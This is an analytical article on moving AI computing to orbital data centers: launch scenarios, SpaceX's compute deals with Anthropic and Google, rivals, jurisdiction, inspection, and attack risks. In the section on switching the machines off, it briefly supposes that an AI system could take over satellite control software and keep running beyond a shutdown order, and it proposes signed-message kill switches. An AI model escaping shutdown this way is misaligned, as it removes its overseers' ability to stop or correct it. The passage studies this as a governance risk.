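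Moving data centers to orbit would save water and land, but operators on the ground can also reduce their use of both. At the average rate for American data centers in 2023, a gigawatt data center on the ground would use about 3.3 billion liters of cooling water a year, as much as 30,000 Americans use at home. An operator in a dry region can avoid most of that with closed cooling loops, which use more electricity. Orbit also avoids the 100 square kilometers of solar farm needed to supply each gigawatt on the ground, but a gas plant would take much less land. People who live near a planned data center can weigh its water and land use and refuse the project, but people under the path of reentering satellites have no comparable process.

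## What would move to orbit and who would control it

Forecasts of AI computing on the ground in 2030 differ about threefold. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Quartz (2026) also reports that the agency expects consumption to more than double by then. Futurum Group, a consultancy, thinks AI alone could need 300 gigawatts. Chip sales have grown so quickly since 2025 that the higher figure is now the better estimate.

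The table compares three outcomes for orbit with 300 gigawatts on the ground. The lower two rows are based on Musk's hope that SpaceX will launch ten times as much each year as the year before.

| Outcome | Launched during 2030 | Working in orbit by the end of 2030 | Share of all AI computing | Starship flights in 2030, at 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit stays experimental | Under 1 gigawatt | Under 1 gigawatt | Up to 0.3% | Under 143 |
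| 10 gigawatts a year | 10 gigawatts | 11 gigawatts | 4% | 1,430 |
| 100 gigawatts a year | 100 gigawatts | 111 gigawatts | 27% | 14,300 |

### If orbit stays experimental

Orbital computing will stay experimental if SpaceX is slow to reuse Starship or can't get more launch permits. Forethought counts 145 permitted Starship flights a year across Texas and Florida and estimates they could carry about half a gigawatt. ABI Research's *Number of Active Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts a similar outcome even for 2035, with up to 18,600 satellites and 1.54 gigawatts of effective capacity. The satellites would process images collected in space, do some work for governments and answer some ordinary AI requests, while frontier AI would stay on the ground.

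Some people in the industry expect faster growth. xAI's head of computing has reportedly bet a counterpart at Anthropic that 1 percent of the world's computing will be in orbit by 2028, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. If the world has 100 gigawatts of AI computing by then, that share would require about 8,300 AI1 satellites.

### If SpaceX launches 10 gigawatts a year

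Launching 10 gigawatts a year would take about four Starship flights a day. Twenty-four ships could make those flights if each flew every six days, as they do in Forethought's slow scenario. In that scenario, 18 ships make 1,095 flights in 2031 and launch about 4 gigawatts. At AI1's stated weight, the same flights could carry nearly twice as much. SpaceX could therefore reach 10 gigawatts a year without flying each ship as often as an airliner, but by 2030 it would need a fleet of reusable ships and many more launch permits.

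Inference would move first, because one satellite can handle a request alone. The part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts at problems could follow. Suppose a company trains a model with 10 gigawatts of computing, and 40 percent of the work is generating these attempts. It could do that work with 4 of the 11 gigawatts in orbit, leaving 7 for customers' requests. It would then need 6 gigawatts on the ground for training instead of 10.

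Some inference would have to stay on Earth for legal reasons, because a satellite that circles the planet 15 times a day can't provide computing within a single region. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with rules on where data is kept.

### If SpaceX launches 100 gigawatts a year

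Putting a hundred gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year would take all the AI chips that Musk expects the industry to make. The chips' owners would send them to orbit only if they had nowhere on the ground to plug them in. Terafab could ease the chip shortage, but its output target is for 2032. By the end of 2030, about 925,000 AI1 satellites would be in orbit, close to the limit in SpaceX's license.

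Forethought's fast scenario reaches nearly the same result, with up to 100 gigawatts operating in orbit by the end of 2030. It assumes that Starship begins deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, which it has done, and that SpaceX achieves rapid reuse by 2027. SpaceX would then need at least 48 ships by early 2028 and more than 10,000 flights in a year.

Even then, companies would have little reason to move full training runs to orbit. Data centers on Earth would have much faster networks than satellites can offer and room for many 10-gigawatt runs, and moving inference to orbit would free more room. If orbital computing succeeds, most training would therefore probably stay on Earth while much of the inference moves to orbit. Regulators who want to see how companies build frontier models could still visit most of the machines involved.

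The experimental outcome is the most likely for 2030. Forethought doubts orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing before then, but considers it credible that much or even most new capacity will go there during the 2030s. Bain & Company, a consultancy, thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale in the early 2030s. Taylor, in *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer*, expects them to extend cloud computing on the ground, not replace it.

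### Who rents SpaceX's computers

SpaceX already earns more than half its revenue by renting out computing, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. All of that computing is on the ground.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1. By June the deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings. In October Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms running into 2029. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

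In its announcement, Anthropic said of orbit only that it had "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX to develop multiple gigawatts of computing capacity there. xAI repeated this in its own announcement and argued that AI's needs were outpacing the power, land and cooling available on Earth. An expression of interest doesn't commit either company to buy or build anything.

Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). This hardware is in xAI's data centers, according to Moon's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (2026). GKToday's *SpaceX Signs Computing-Power Agreement With Google* reports that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. A smaller customer, the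 start-up Reflection AI, will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026).

None of the three companies has publicly committed to renting computing in orbit. Their contracts all end in 2029 or sooner, and whether they agree to use computing in orbit when they renew will be a better test of demand.

SpaceX and its largest tenant currently depend on each other. Cape Fear Advisors found that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting SpaceX's computers in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take them back but that the opposite was more likely, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

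Later that month he said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026)) and that Google also wanted more (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026)). Musk has a reason to talk up demand. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* says he is acquiring computing capacity far faster than SpaceX can use it and urgently needs large tenants.

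### How orbit would change the balance

If AI computing moved to orbit, SpaceX would own the rockets, the satellites, the Starlink network that carries their data, and xAI, which competes with many of SpaceX's customers. It might also own a chip factory with Tesla. A company that loses its data center lease on Earth can rent from another cloud provider or, if it owns the chips, move them to another building, but it couldn't move chips off a satellite. Even a company that bought its own AI1 satellites would need SpaceX to launch replacements about every five years.

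When launch capacity is short, SpaceX could favor its own models by launching its own satellites first. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Tokos (2026) urges the United States to take anticompetitive behavior by the major satellite communications companies seriously. SpaceX has launched internet satellites for Amazon and OneWeb, which compete with Starlink, but those launches took up a tiny share of its flights. A rival that wanted thousands of Starship flights would be competing for capacity that SpaceX needs for Starmind.

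SpaceX is gaining a large share of AI computing before it launches any into orbit. Analysts at the bank Nomura estimate that it became Nvidia's largest customer in the second half of 2026 and will receive 20 to 40 percent of the 72-chip racks Nvidia ships in 2027, 钛媒体 reports. SpaceX aims to have 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but S&P Global (2026) considers about 15 more likely.

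SpaceX itself depends heavily on Nvidia. Bavto (2026) points out that building so much around one supplier's design concentrates the risk of delay in a single supply chain. Because SpaceX wants to use the same computer on Earth and in orbit, a fault or shortage could delay its work in both places.

If SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts a year, its satellites alone would give it about a quarter of the world's AI computing by the end of 2030. At 10 gigawatts a year, its data centers on the ground would probably still matter more to its market power than its satellites.

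### The rivals

Other companies have announced large constellations, but what they have flown is small:

| Project | Planned size | Progress | Rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Suncatcher | Clusters of satellites carrying Google's own chips | Test satellites due in 2027 | Cost estimates based on Starship |
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 satellites | One 60-kilogram satellite launched in 2025 | SpaceX's Falcon 9 for the first satellite |
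| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | 51,600 satellites | Applied to the FCC in March 2026 | Its own New Glenn |
| China's Three-Body constellation | 2,800 satellites | 12 launched in 2025 | Chinese rockets |

Google rents computers from SpaceX, may supply chips for a second version of AI1, and, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's page, owns a significant stake in the company. It is also developing a competing constellation. Its test satellites could fly on several existing rockets, but its case for a full constellation depends on launch prices that only Starship is close to offering.

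Starcloud also needs a rocket like Starship. Forethought reports that the company wants to dock computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central structure. Connecting the modules physically would avoid the slow links that make training across separate satellites difficult, but nobody has assembled anything like this in space.

Blue Origin can launch its own satellites, though far fewer at a time. New Glenn carries 45 tons to low orbit, and a larger version that might fly in 2027 would carry at least 70. If each of the 51,600 satellites weighed as much as an AI1 (1.7 to 2.1 tons), launching them all would take roughly 2,000 to 2,400 flights of the current New Glenn. Blue Origin has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage, so it would have to build a new one for each flight.

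The Chinese satellites have run Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba. ABI Research classes Adaspace, the company building the constellation, among the operators of small, kilowatt-scale computers. American companies don't control any of Adaspace's launch supply, but Forethought doesn't expect China's large Long March 9 rocket to fly until sometime between 2030 and 2033.

China is also building ground stations and partnerships in Africa and South America, according to the University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026). The paper treats computing in orbit as both a geopolitical and a commercial contest. Ground stations abroad would help China control satellites and serve foreign customers, but they would not make up for its lack of a large reusable rocket.

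SpaceX's clearest advantage over its American rivals is in launch. Chips are a smaller obstacle for them. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a Vera Rubin module designed for space, so SpaceX won't be the only company with access to such hardware.

### Which country's law applies

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming space as territory, but the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Each country must also authorize and continually supervise what its companies do in space. SpaceX is an American company with an American license, so the United States has the right and the duty to supervise Starmind.

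Developments Today's *The Final Frontier for Cloud Computing* warns that operators could register data centers in countries with weak privacy laws. SpaceX could not easily do this. A country can register a satellite only if it takes part in the launch, for example by arranging it or providing the site. American companies also need an FAA license, even to launch from abroad. A start-up based in a permissive country would have more freedom, especially if it didn't use an American rocket.

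*In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) asks who owns data that a company stores and processes beyond national borders. Moving a computer into orbit does not by itself change who owns the data on it. European privacy law would also still apply to companies that offer services to people in the European Union, wherever they process the data. Enforcement could be harder because investigators can't visit a satellite. Laws that require companies to keep data inside a particular country would probably rule out satellites.

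Export controls apply less clearly to data centers in orbit. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, notes that AI rules assume a data center stays in one place, within one government's jurisdiction. Under American export regulations, launching an item into space does not count as exporting it, though transferring control of a satellite to a foreign company can. The rules on AI chips have mainly limited where companies ship them, not who rents them remotely. Renting an AI1 to a Chinese developer would therefore raise much the same legal question as renting it a rack in Virginia.

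The Space Review argues that wealthy Western companies would take even more of the limited usable space in low orbit from poorer countries, which have had the least access to it. Those countries could gain computing that their power grids can't support, but they would depend on a foreign company and its government to keep providing it.

### Inspecting the machines

Most AI governance proposals rely on audits, but the National Law Review points out that nobody can physically examine a computer in orbit or confirm that its operator has deleted data. It suggests certifying satellites before launch and using remote attestation.

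In remote attestation, a chip holds a secret key installed by its maker. When the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the record with that key. An inspector on the ground checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. This works only if the inspector trusts the chip's maker and can examine the approved software. It also doesn't reveal everything that users ask the software to do.

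Orbit removes one weakness of this method, since nobody can open the satellite after launch and tamper with its chips. An inspection at the factory would stay valid longer than one in a building where technicians come and go. But the inspector would have to watch the satellite until launch, and SpaceX would have to agree to disclose any changes to the approved software.

An infrared telescope might also show whether a satellite was computing, though not what it was computing, because its radiators would cool quickly if the chips stopped. Nobody appears to have published a study of how accurate this would be or how many satellites one telescope could monitor.

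### Switching the machines off

The US government could order SpaceX to shut down the chips, revoke its license or prosecute its executives. Because Starmind would send its results through Starlink, the government could also order SpaceX to cut that connection. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) warns that companies are creating a digital territory "immune to the 'kill-switches' of sovereign states", which is an exaggeration in the case of the United States.

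All of these methods rely on SpaceX to carry out the order. If the operator of a data center on the ground refuses, police can enter the building and disconnect the power, but chips in orbit would go on receiving sunlight for years. They could also keep running if attackers, or an AI system itself, took over the software that controls the satellites. Cutting the satellites off from Starlink would stop most of the harm they could do on Earth, but only if the attackers had no other way to reach them.

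A simple safeguard would be to have each satellite turn off its chips unless it received a signed message from the ground every few hours. The hardware would be cheap, but it would be harder to decide who should hold the signing keys and to stop an enemy from shutting down the constellation by blocking the messages. No published analysis appears to have worked out such a system for a million satellites.

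Other governments have less power. They can ban Starlink from their territory, which would keep most of their residents from reaching Starmind through it, but they can't stop Starmind from serving anyone else. Musk can also withhold service, as he did in 2022 when he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. A country that relied on AI in orbit would be exposed to similar decisions.

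### Theft, jamming and attack

Forethought concludes that an orbital data center would be harder to steal from than one on the ground, but easier to destroy. A satellite has no staff on board to bribe and no ports where a visitor could plug in a device. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the parameters that make up the finished model. RAND, a research organization, has defined levels of protection for weights, and no existing data center reaches the highest, which would resist the most capable governments.

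Model weights in orbit would still pass through ground stations and control centers, and attackers could tamper with a satellite at the factory. In 2022 hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe by attacking Viasat's ground network. A company that trained its model on Earth would also have copies there, so moving the weights to orbit would protect them only if the company secured its data centers on the ground equally well.

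Jammers could cut users off without damaging the satellites. In 2026, Iranian jamming made Starlink lose more than 80 percent of its data packets. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but did not fully restore service. Laser links between satellites are much harder to jam, so an attack like this would mainly affect users near the jammers.

Shooting down satellites one by one would cost more than replacing them. Forethought puts the price of an anti-satellite missile in the tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million each, destroying a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would cost about $166 billion, nearly four times what the satellites and their chips would cost under the assumptions used earlier. But an attacker that did not care about its own satellites could release debris into a crowded band and threaten every satellite there. A nuclear explosion in orbit could also disable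 many satellites at once. In 2022 the United States pledged to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, but wider arms control talks have made little progress.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, wants governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centers before anyone deploys them. It argues that a purely civilian center should not be treated like one that helps direct attacks. That distinction would be hard to apply to Starmind, because the same satellite could answer a student's question and analyze a military image a second later. SpaceX could reserve certain satellites for military work, but an enemy would have to know which ones they were and believe that the others did no military work.
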